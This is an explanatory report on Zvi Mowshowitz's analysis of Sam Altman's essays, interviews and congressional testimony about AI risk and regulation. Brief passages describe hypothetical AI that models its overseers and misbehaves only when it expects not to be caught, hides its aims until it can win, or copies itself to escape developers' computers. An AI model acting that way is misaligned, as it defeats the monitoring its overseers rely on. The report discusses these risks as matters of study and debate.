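# Zvi Mowshowitz on Sam Altman's Public Statements and Credibility

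## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and how does he read Sam Altman's statements?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence (AI) weekly. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2023 Mowshowitz has gone through Altman's essays, interviews and testimony to the US Congress, often passage by passage. He has come to think that Altman now plays down dangers he once described plainly, and that nobody should take Altman's assurances on trust.

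In the Complex Systems podcast interview *Bet on it*, Mowshowitz recalls playing the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and writing about it for roughly ten years. He then bet on sports, helped found MetaMed, a personalised-medicine company that lasted a few years, worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and traded cryptocurrency. In *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, he tells new subscribers that his newsletter began with essays on how to think well, then turned to Covid in 2020 and later to AI. His weekly AI post had reached number 197 by 3 December 2026. He calls himself a rationalist, meaning a member of a largely online community that tries to reason carefully from evidence and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. He does not call himself an effective altruist, a member of a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and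 careers.

Altman has published essays on a personal blog for more than a decade. In 2015 he warned that a superhuman machine might wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal. His later essays dwell on AI's benefits. Platformer lists "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) and "The Intelligence Age" (2024), and finds them notable because Altman had spent years warning about AI's destructive potential. OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove him in November 2023, an episode Mowshowitz calls the Battle of the Board. Altman was still running the company in September 2026. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he argued that month that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace.

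### The terms, and what Mowshowitz expects

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. Superintelligence, which Mowshowitz often calls ASI, for artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 defines a superintelligent system as one that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters when reading older statements. In June 2025, Mowshowitz noted in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that some people already called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, while everyone agreed that superintelligence did not yet exist.

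Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend or want. Altman cites social media feeds as an example of misalignment because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. Mowshowitz replies that these feeds are aligned well enough, but with the companies that run them, so anyone who promises alignment still has to explain whose wishes the system will serve. Existential risk is the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humanity.

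Mowshowitz thinks disaster is more likely than not if companies build superintelligence on the present course. He put the chance at about 70% in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, a podcast interview from late 2025, and gave the same figure in early 2026. He refuses to be more precise. His main argument is against relying on several imperfect layers of monitoring, which many people hope will catch each other's misses. He expects the layers to fail at about the same time, because a system clever enough to model its overseers will misbehave only when it predicts that it will get away with it. He also expects trouble when each generation of AI helps to train the next, because errors will accumulate if every generation merely tries to copy its values onward. In the 2025 interview, he warned listeners that he is "not actually a machine learning expert"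 and that they should not lean on his technical ideas.

This view of the risk shapes how he reads Altman. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people solve very hard problems first, so to him an essay about its benefits that gives those problems a few lines leaves out the most important subject. A reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may not notice anything missing.

### His interests

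Mowshowitz has no shares in OpenAI's chief rival, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded after leaving in 2020. In *OpenAI #16*, an April 2026 post, he writes that he turned down "an obviously fantastic investment" in the company to avoid both bias and the appearance of it. He has also advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money to AI safety groups, on whom to support. He therefore associates with people who share his worries and has had some influence over which of them get funding.

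Turning down the shares removed a financial motive for disparaging OpenAI, but he still openly favors Anthropic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, recorded in early 2026, he said that Anthropic tries to build models that want to become better, which might correct errors from one generation to the next, whereas he saw OpenAI's approach as copying a set of rules that can only decay. He thought humanity's chances were "substantially better" if Anthropic reached superintelligence first.

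In his April 2026 post, Mowshowitz describes a backer who offered to fund a company of his, then called the offer unrealistic after Mowshowitz had acted on it. This damaged a friendship that took years to repair. He tells the story while discussing OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power to its superalignment team, which it announced in 2023 to solve the alignment of superintelligence and dissolved in 2024. His personal experience may well sharpen his tone, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI kept its promise.

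His hostility has limits. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "an excellent warning" about smarter-than-human AI. When Altman said the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear watchdog) for AI, Mowshowitz wondered in *AI #156 Part 2* whether this was a good sign.

### How he works through a text

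The statements by Altman that figure most in Mowshowitz's case are these:

- May 2023: testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee
- September 2024: the essay "The Intelligence Age"
- January 2025: the essay "Reflections", and an interview with Bloomberg
- May 2025: testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee
- June 2025: the essay "The Gentle Singularity"

He has since written about an October 2025 conversation between Altman and the economist Tyler Cowen and, in *AI #157*, about an interview Altman gave at an AI summit in India in early 2026.

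Mowshowitz's response to Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" is typical. He begins by thanking Altman for publishing it and says it contains much that is good. He then quotes and answers it passage by passage, often focusing on small words. For example, Altman wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out the "may", then argues that even without it Altman is predicting only that people in the 2030s will be alive, since people also did those things in 1000 BCE.

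Altman's plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and Mowshowitz complains that Altman gives no technical account of how to solve alignment. Mowshowitz also includes other people's reactions, some of which conflict. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Altman's description of the alignment problem, and Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, answered that the goal looked right even if Altman was wildly optimistic about reaching it.

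Mowshowitz also asks what Altman gains if people believe him. He found it hard not to read the essay as a soothing message that ends in "so don't regulate me". But he sometimes argues Altman's side. When the journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policies a richer world could consider, Mowshowitz wrote the reply he thought an honest Altman would give. It said that proposals that force painful trade-offs invite attack, and that it is foolish to make them before anyone has to choose. Mowshowitz called this a strong argument.

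Reasoning from motive is the weakest part of Mowshowitz's method. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had feared the fight over his removal would be terrible for AI safety. In *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*, Mowshowitz replied that Altman could have backed a handover to a new chief executive, and concluded that he had been willing to gamble with safety to keep power. A reader objected that this was uncharitable, as Altman might sincerely have believed that other outcomes were worse for safety. The objection is sound, because the inference works only if Altman shared Mowshowitz's view of the alternatives. Incentives can also explain too much, including behaviour that seems to go against them. Mowshowitz suspects that Altman spoke candidly about risk for longer than suited the business, but concedes that even this may have benefited the business, since it helped to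 keep idealistic employees.

Mowshowitz treats interviews slightly differently. In *On Sam Altman's Second Conversation with Tyler Cowen*, he lists the main points as bullets with his comments nested beneath them, and tells readers to assume he is paraphrasing unless he uses quotation marks. Readers who need Altman's exact words can find them in the transcript. Mowshowitz also claims that the whole conversation rests on an unspoken agreement not to mention existential risk. That looks a little too strong, because Altman at least touched on the subject. The summary published with Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* lists among the topics why Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover.

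### Bounded Distrust

Mowshowitz uses the term "Bounded Distrust" for working out what he can still believe from a source he does not fully trust. The term comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Bounded Distrust* (January 2022) imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it broadcast live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. The liberal believes the report, and Alexander thinks this is reasonable because inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything Fox had done before.

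Mowshowitz answered at length in *On Bounded Distrust*. He accepted Alexander's central idea that a source may break its stated rules and still keep to unstated ones, and that a person who knows those rules, the incentives and the consequences of getting caught can learn a good deal from it. He would believe Fox in this case because the claim is specific and physical, people would quickly discover a falsehood, and getting caught would hurt Fox more than the story would help it. The story also goes against Fox's political interests, there is footage, and Fox is not in the habit of telling this kind of lie. If there were no footage and the story came from a channel that would welcome it, his confidence would drop from near certainty to about 95%. He disagreed with Alexander about how well the rules still hold, since he thought that by 2022 the consequences of breaking them had become much milder.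 He also warned of what he calls the One Time, when the stakes are so high that a source will sacrifice its credibility for a single lie.

His shorter guide, *How to Bounded Distrust*, turns this into advice for reading the news. A headline can contradict the article beneath it. Reporters are not allowed to state a checkable falsehood in the body, but they can omit facts, quote selectively and insinuate. Mowshowitz infers that the reporter has used the strongest wording the facts allowed and included every fact that supports the story. If an article only vaguely links someone to a scandal, the reporter probably had nothing firmer.

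He applied this to the most hostile recent coverage of Altman. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an 18,000-word profile in The New Yorker with a headline about whether Altman could be trusted. Mowshowitz judged it mostly fair and "definitely fully within the rules of Bounded Distrust", but placed it in a school of journalism that makes things look suspicious. He thought Farrow and Marantz could have cut some material, and he found some of the framing more of a "gotcha" than he liked. He accepted the documents and the attributed accounts, which matched his earlier reporting on the Battle of the Board, and discounted the suspicious tone. One passage he reprints gives the price of Altman's house and mentions that it once had a cantilevered infinity pool. A fact-checker can confirm such details, but they have no bearing on whether Altman is honest. Mowshowitz also sided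 with Altman's version of his falling-out with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder.

By the same reasoning, a specific factual claim Altman makes to Congress deserves more belief than the same claim in casual talk, because knowingly false testimony can be a crime. A blog essay about the 2030s carries almost no such risk, because nobody can check its forecasts for years, and even then the author can point to the word "may". In his 2022 list, Mowshowitz also gives weight to statements against the speaker's interest. By that standard, a warning from Altman that makes regulation of OpenAI more likely counts for more than a reassurance that makes it less likely, unless the warning also brings in recruits or money.

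### Four kinds of charge

Mowshowitz tends to mix his complaints about Altman together. On lying, he argues that no single incident is conclusive but that together they show a clear pattern. That argument depends on the strength of the individual incidents, which differ in kind and need different evidence. This report sorts them into its own categories, not Mowshowitz's.

A **false statement** is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. The accuser has to show what Altman said and that it was untrue, and to call it a lie, they also have to show that he knew it was untrue. Private conversations rarely leave a record that could prove this, and several of the disputes in the New Yorker profile end with Altman not remembering the exchange.

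A **misleading omission** may leave the audience with the wrong picture even when every sentence is true. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the audience needed to know, which depends on the size of the risk. Most of Mowshowitz's criticism of "The Gentle Singularity" is about omissions, so it will persuade people roughly to the extent that they share his 70% estimate of that risk.

A **broken promise** is easier to judge because readers can compare the commitment with what followed. The leading example is OpenAI's pledge to give its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. A broken promise is also a false statement only if the person who made it never meant to keep it, which the breach alone does not show.

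Mowshowitz also accuses Altman of **changing his position to suit his audience**, playing up the risks of AI when that was useful and playing them down when it was not. People are entitled to change their minds, especially about a technology that has changed this fast, so the timing of the statements matters a great deal. Contradicting himself to two audiences in the same month would be strong evidence of insincerity. A warning in 2015 and a reassurance in 2025 are much weaker evidence, unless the shift tracks OpenAI's needs more closely than anything Altman could have learned in between.

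## What does he object to in Altman's essays about the future?

### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024. He argues that deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT, keeps improving as developers add computing power and data, and that people will solve whatever problems remain. He expects children to have virtual tutors, everyone to have a team of virtual experts, and triumphs such as fixing the climate to eventually become commonplace. He writes that superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days (!)", though it may take longer. If "a few thousand" means two or three thousand, the date would fall between March 2030 and December 2032.

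Mowshowitz gave the essay only a few paragraphs in that week's newsletter. He welcomed its optimism and its stated timeline, although he described the timeline as being for AGI when Altman had given it for superintelligence, a much stronger claim. He objected to what he calls the "mere tool" assumption, that AI will remain a tool that people control however capable it becomes. In Altman's future, all the new intelligence goes towards what people want, and Altman never considers that it might not. Mowshowitz complained that Altman admitted none of the real risks, and worried that Altman had decided to act as if the hardest problems did not exist.

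Mowshowitz's complaint goes slightly too far. *Can AI Really Save the Future*, by the lawyer Ralph Losey, reprints most of the essay, including a passage where Altman mentions "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and risks that people must learn to navigate. But the only dangers Altman names are disruption to jobs and a shortage of computing power, which could leave AI to the rich and start wars. Axios, in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), also noted that week that Altman did not try to answer the experts who fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers. Losey, who admires Altman, pointed to other omissions, including biased training data, deepfakes and a possible war over Taiwan's chip factories. Any short, hopeful essay will leave out somebody's main worry, but Mowshowitz's complaint is more serious than Losey's if the danger he has in mind is as large as he thinks.

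### Shipping products and learning from them

Altman did say in "Reflections", in January 2025, how OpenAI means to deal with danger. He wrote that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, so that society has time to adapt and the company can learn from experience. He told Bloomberg in an interview published the same week that his sense of the dangers was roughly unchanged. He expected potentially serious trouble soon in cybersecurity and biology, and thought the long-term risks were real but hard to picture. He also believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

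Mowshowitz quoted both passages in *OpenAI #10* and called the silence around them deafening, since Altman had announced in the same essay that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence. He objects to relying on iterative deployment for superintelligence. He guessed that it had so far done more good than harm for safety, even though it drives the race forward and slow change makes people less likely to notice how far things have gone.

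His view of a smaller problem helps explain why. In *AI #84* he plays down AI scam calls, because society can wait for some to happen, adjust, and adjust again. That works because each scam does limited damage, somebody notices, and people can still respond. If an AI took control, nobody could respond. A system that hid its aims until it could win would also have passed every earlier test.

OpenAI defends its policy of releasing models step by step on the ground that progress is continuous. It once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and thinks developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agreed that releases help for now, given proper precautions. But he expects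 thresholds at which greater capability both makes safety methods stop working and makes failures more dangerous. He thinks releasing models step by step is wise only if the developer uses it partly to decide when to stop.

Experience supports Altman's policy, since developers discovered many faults in chatbots only after millions of people had used them. His word "only" is harder to defend, because developers can also learn from models they keep inside the laboratory. The laboratory is a better place to find out whether a model would try to seize control.

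### "The Gentle Singularity"

Mowshowitz wrote a far longer reply to Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. A singularity, in this sense, is a point at which machines smarter than people make technology advance too fast for anyone to follow. Altman writes that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Researchers use AI to do AI research, the money AI makes pays for more data centres, and he expects that robots will soon build more robots. Fortune (2025) reported the following week that new research suggested Altman might be right. Mowshowitz accepts most of this and expects similar machines on a similar schedule, but he disagrees with Altman about what would happen to the people living alongside them.

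Altman observes that the world so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Mowshowitz replies that the world will look strange once superintelligence is actually built, not while it is only close. He adds that people quickly get used to strange things and that most have not discovered what existing systems can do. He himself had not found the time to work out everything he could do with o3.

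Altman has a better argument than the one Mowshowitz answers. Exponential progress, Altman writes, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Someone in 2020 who heard that systems close to AGI would exist by 2025 would probably have expected more upheaval than there was. This counts against predictions of upheaval at that level of ability, but it is much weaker evidence about the next level, because a smooth rise in ability can still abruptly change who is needed. Chess programs improved gradually for decades, yet the world champion went from beating the best of them to losing within a couple of years.

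Mowshowitz was less fair about the 2030s. When he mocked how little the line about families and lakes promises, he did not quote the next paragraph, where Altman predicts that in other very important ways the decade is "likely going to be wildly different from any time that has come before". Altman used "may" in the comforting sentence but "likely" in the unsettling one, which suggests he was not trying to lull his readers. He presumably promised so little because he was listing what he thinks matters most in life. Even so, people can go on loving their families only if they are alive and have enough to live on, and Altman takes both for granted.

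### Adapting to something better than people

Altman is confident because he thinks people can adapt to almost anything. They found new work after the industrial revolution, and he expects them to do so again. He says a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are fake, and he hopes jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us.

Mowshowitz answers that people cannot adapt to decapitation or to losing the resources they need to live, and cannot compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Earlier inventions were tools that let people do more, so there was always new work for people. If AI does everything better, it will do the new jobs better too, except those that only count when a human does them.

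Mowshowitz passes over Altman's answer to this, which is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. If so, the exception Mowshowitz allows might be large, and people may keep paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians. An economist could add that it can pay to employ someone who is worse at everything, as long as the better worker is scarce and has more valuable things to do. But Altman predicts that robots will build robots, making them abundant, and that the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity. Once a machine can do a job for pennies, no employer has reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. The nurses and musicians might escape this, but their customers would still need incomes to pay them.

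Those incomes would have to come from property, or from the generosity of whoever owns the machines. Mowshowitz thinks a very rich society would choose to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but nothing would force it to. He also doubts that people could rely on their property. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* uses the phrase "economic normal" for the assumption that savings keep their value and that people keep their basic rights and their access to things like water and sunlight, and he does not think that assumption is remotely safe. His case against using the industrial revolution as a precedent is strong, but his case that people must end up worse off is weaker, because so much depends on whether they still control the AIs.

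### The chess example

Altman also writes that "the merge happens slowly", and that some people will probably decide to "plug in" through interfaces between brain and computer. He does not define the merge, but the usual hope is that people who join with AI will be able to keep up with it. Mowshowitz tests that hope against the history of chess:

1. At first, people beat the programs.
2. The programs overtook people, but for a while a person and a program together could beat a program alone.
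3. The programs improved until the person added nothing.
4. Today players may train with programs, but they compete without them, because the point is to have two people play.

In chess, the merge was the second stage, and it was brief. Mowshowitz expects much other work to follow the same pattern. Declining to plug in would be like declining to own a phone, except that the AI could also take your job. But if the AI does the job better alone, plugging in would not get the job back.

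His other example was medical diagnosis, where he thought a doctor who rejects the AI's opinion is arguably already doing harm. The evidence he had discussed in *AI #84* is mixed. In one study, doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 77%, and GPT-4 alone scored around 90%. But for the accuracy of the final diagnosis, GPT-4 scored 66% and the doctors 62%, and Mowshowitz wrote that people mostly care about accuracy. The doctors who had GPT-4 also tended not to change their minds, so they may have done badly because they ignored good advice rather than because they had nothing to add. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap between AI and doctors has presumably widened.

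Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas in most work people argue about what counts as success. Somebody may still have to settle that after machines have become better at everything else. A direct link to the brain might also achieve more than a player consulting a screen. But with any link, once the machine is good enough alone, the slower human has to contribute something worth waiting for. People might still plug in because they enjoy it, but it isn't a reliable way to stay competitive.

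### Altman's plan

Altman suggests first aligning AI with "what we collectively really want over the long-term", then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated, and trusting a resilient society to learn from its mistakes. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on.

The dispute between Eli Lifland and Jeffrey Ladish over the first step was partly about Altman's example of the social media feed. Lifland was more worried that nobody will be able to align superintelligence with any goal, short-term or long-term. Ladish replied that Altman's target already covers this worry, since anyone who can align an AI with a long-term goal can align it with a goal. Lifland then narrowed his objection to the example, which he thought gave the wrong impression. Both were right. Altman asks for the correct thing, but a reader who has only the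 feed in mind will think the problem is greed. Companies know how to build a feed that serves its users better and choose not to, whereas nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue a chosen aim.

Mowshowitz calls the plan as a whole contradictory. If a user asks for something that most people would rather the AI did not do, an AI that serves the collective will must refuse, while one that serves the user must comply. Altman's broad bounds are a sensible answer, since laws already let people do as they like within limits that others set. But he does not say who would set the limits, or how anyone would enforce them on a superintelligence available to everybody. Mowshowitz also asks how keeping power away from any one country fits with the talk of America winning a race.

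He also worries that the second step could undo the first. Even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, firms that handed more of their decisions to AI would outcompete firms that kept a person involved. The other firms would have to follow, until people had little say left. Writers on AI risk call this gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it requires neither a disobedient AI nor a malicious user.

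Altman can reply that concentrated power would be worse. OpenAI argues that the future is safer if many people hold power, because more of them can help build defences. In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz does not propose a distribution of power he would prefer. He also concedes that technical method was not the essay's subject, and he has praised OpenAI for laying out its safety thinking in detail elsewhere. His remaining complaint is that Altman gave the problem on which everything else depends only one item in a list of two, with little indication of how hard it might be.

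Altman wanted the world to start talking about the broad bounds soon, and Mowshowitz accused him of saying "you first". Mowshowitz accepted that Altman had good reason not to name future policies yet, but not that people could safely wait until after superintelligence to choose them. A social contract depends on each side having something to offer or withhold, and by then most people may have nothing. OpenAI has since joined the conversation with 13 pages of ideas, published in April 2026, on matters such as taxes and the length of the workday. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported that critics saw them as a cover for avoiding regulation. Dean Ball writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's Strategic Futures team will ask how to restructure a free society for AI while preserving individual rights.

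### What he credits, and what the forecasts can show

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing and thought some readers needed to hear how good a world with well-directed AI could be. Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, and Mowshowitz relayed a comment from Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI that this was close to Epoch's own estimate of 0.3, which was about 90% below earlier estimates. He also made the same complaint about *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company Mowshowitz prefers. He wrote that Amodei, too, spends most of his essay waving away the important concerns.

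Altman also gave dates for some of his forecasts. In "Reflections" he thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025, and by June he was writing that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived. He then predicted 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". Mowshowitz called this bold, depending on what counts as a novel insight.

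Altman's later dates, 2027 for robots that work in the real world and the early 2030s for superintelligence, have yet to arrive. All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Each one that comes true is a reason to take Altman more seriously on that subject rather than dismiss his timelines as salesmanship.

Altman's claim that the singularity will be gentle is a separate prediction, about what happens to people once AI outdoes them at everything. An AI that produces novel insights on request provides almost no evidence about that, because people still choose its questions and can throw away its wrong answers, while they may not be able to get rid of a superintelligence. If Altman is also right about how soon superintelligence will come, there is less time to complete the first step of his plan.

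## How does he say Altman's message on risk and regulation changed?

Mowshowitz thinks Altman went from warning about extinction and asking the government to require licences to opposing any rule that would bind OpenAI. Altman's words support much of this, although Mowshowitz overstates what Altman said in 2025.

### Before OpenAI

Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In the second part he called on governments to regulate the technology's development.

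Altman talked the same way in public. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported remarks from an interview Altman gave at an Airbnb conference that June. Altman said AI would probably destroy the world, though people would build some great companies first. That was at least half a joke, but he also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. OpenAI did not exist until that December, so these remarks are the best evidence of what Altman thought before he had an AI company to protect.

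### The 2023 hearing

In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said people were understandably anxious about how AI could change their lives, and added, "We are too" (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023).

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might, intentionally or not, use it to kill everyone. He then asked which rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives Altman's three:

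- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
- A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release. One would check whether it could copy itself and escape from the developer's computers.
- Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

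Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted less regulation than Altman did, and told Graham she didn't think a new agency was necessary.

When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, Altman told her he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. He said getting there might take a long while.

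Mowshowitz wrote that week that Altman was the best prepared of the witnesses and the only one to give Kennedy a clear answer, though Mowshowitz would have liked stronger rules. He also noted angry posts accusing Altman of wanting licences to keep out competitors. Altman had, however, repeatedly asked senators to spare small companies and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Mowshowitz added that he would oppose regulation himself if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control.

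Altman was less forthcoming about extinction than his answer to Kennedy suggests. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested he might have meant jobs. Altman talked about jobs and did not correct him. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so he evidently still believed in the danger. He did not contradict himself, but he left out the most important part when speaking to the people he was asking to act.

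### The 2025 hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), introducing the *Transcript* for Tech Policy Press, saw a notable shift from the hearing two years earlier, when Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation.

The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would harm America's chances to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country short of any of these cannot make the best models. He added that if rules stop American companies from building what people want, people will use a better product from somewhere else. Most of this is an argument against restricting data and construction, and has little to do with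 approving finished models.

Altman later gave a better reason. OpenAI often launches a product everywhere except the EU and a few other places, because those places require a long process before a model can be released. He expected that people there would have to wait months even for some models that were quite safe.

Altman's attitude to other countries also changed. In 2023 he told Graham that AI needed standards or controls with global effect. In 2025 he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services such as ChatGPT. He put aside his prepared remarks to describe learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, called American innovation "magic", and said he didn't want to live in Europe either.

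In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz described "the final form of Altman's pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation". He wrote that Altman acted as if AI posed no major dangers, not even mass unemployment.

### Approval and testing

Mowshowitz begins his post with Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing, in which Altman says it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before releasing them. He then asks whether OpenAI plans not to vet its systems. One reader called this a straw man because OpenAI does test its models and publishes the results. Another replied that OpenAI does this voluntarily, and for now.

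The first reader was right about what Altman said. The phrase about vetting is Lima-Strong's, and Cruz had asked only about prior government approval. An approval rule bars a company from releasing a model until an official agrees, while a duty to test requires it to run tests and perhaps publish them but lets it decide when to release.

Altman rejected an approval requirement, but none of the exchanges on regulation settled whether he would accept a duty to test. Senator John Hickenlooper came closest when he asked whether independent evaluations could help, but he specified that they would be voluntary. Altman called outside testers "a critical part of that process", describing what OpenAI already did without saying what the law should require. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added, "I think some policy is good".

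Mowshowitz also quotes a more accurate summary by Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy. Wildeford wrote that Altman had proposed a licensing agency while Biden was president and now called it disastrous to require government approval before release. This is a real reversal, because a government that can withhold licences and require models to pass tests before release is approving them in advance.

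Altman could argue that his answers were consistent, because he told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for systems approaching AGI, whereas Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general. But he did not mention this exception to Cruz, and it mattered more by then because he had written in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Schatz told the witnesses, including Altman, that nobody on the committee, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval, although Altman had proposed something close to it two years earlier.

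### Checking the satire

Most of Mowshowitz's post retells the hearing as a comedy sketch. He warns readers that only the words in quotation marks are real and that he was "maximizing truthiness", and he prints a selection of literal quotations at the end. Readers who forget the warning will come away with a harsher picture of Altman than the transcript supports.

In the sketch, Altman says it would be terrible if the government tried to set standards. In the transcript, he says he is nervous about setting them too early, but is content for a government body to adopt standards that industry works out. Mowshowitz still has a point, since this would let the companies write their own rules. Altman was also less keen than the other three witnesses on involving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards. When asked whether the country needed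 it to set them for AI, the others said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Cruz ended by asking about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach sounded great. In Mowshowitz's version, Altman replies that Congress can call it whatever it likes so long as it doesn't meaningfully regulate him. Altman had earlier told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

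That is a reasonable worry for any company. But a House committee was then proposing to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without passing a federal law to replace them, which Mowshowitz called "literally nothing". If Congress blocks the states and then fails to act, a company that asks for one federal framework will get none. This is why he thinks Altman's call for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" amounts to a call for no regulation. He is right about the House proposal, but Altman did not endorse a ban with nothing to replace it.

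Mowshowitz is too harsh about Altman's attitude to everyday harms. Altman told Senator Gary Peters that this technological revolution might differ from earlier ones in its speed, and that nobody knew how fast it would go. He expected people to adapt, as he does in his essays, but he did not deny that jobs would disappear. He also volunteered that people were starting to rely on chatbots for emotional support and that somebody ought to watch this carefully. He called privacy a growing problem because people tell AI systems so much about themselves.

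The transcript does support Mowshowitz on catastrophic risk, though. Senator John Fetterman asked Altman to address people who worry about the singularity. Altman said he felt small next to the technology, thought it tremendously exciting to live through, and recommended "humility and some caution". He said nothing about losing control of it. Mowshowitz called this a dodge and noted that Fetterman's question was the only one on the subject. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, rather than Altman, brought up the possibility of someone using a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon.

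Whether Altman opposed "all meaningful regulation" depends on what counts as meaningful. In 2025 he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should be based on risk, and he accepted that there must be guardrails. But he proposed nothing comparable to the three specific rules for the most powerful models that he had proposed in 2023.

### Why he changed

Altman explained the change to Schatz by saying that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. The delays in Europe are an example, and a sensible person could conclude from them that requiring approval has bigger drawbacks than it first seemed to.

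However, the delays do not undermine his 2023 argument that AGI would be powerful enough to need the treatment society gives other very powerful technologies. Someone who still believed that, but had learned that approval was slow, would presumably look for a quicker way to guard against the same danger. Altman already had two options, compulsory tests and independent audits, and could have kept them while dropping the licence. He didn't, which is the strongest reason to doubt that experience explains the whole change.

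Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes", which had changed a lot in two years. The hearings fit this guess well. Blumenthal opened the first by regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time, and Altman asked for regulation. Cruz opened the second by attacking Biden's AI rules, and Altman said he was inspired by what Cruz had said. Altman also adjusted his answers to individual senators. He told Cruz, a Republican, that requiring approval would be disastrous, and he told Schatz and Klobuchar, both Democrats, that some rules were good. These answers are compatible, but he gave each senator the one they were most likely to welcome.

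IBM faced the same senators in 2023 and declined to ask for an agency, so the senators' mood can't fully explain why Altman asked for one.

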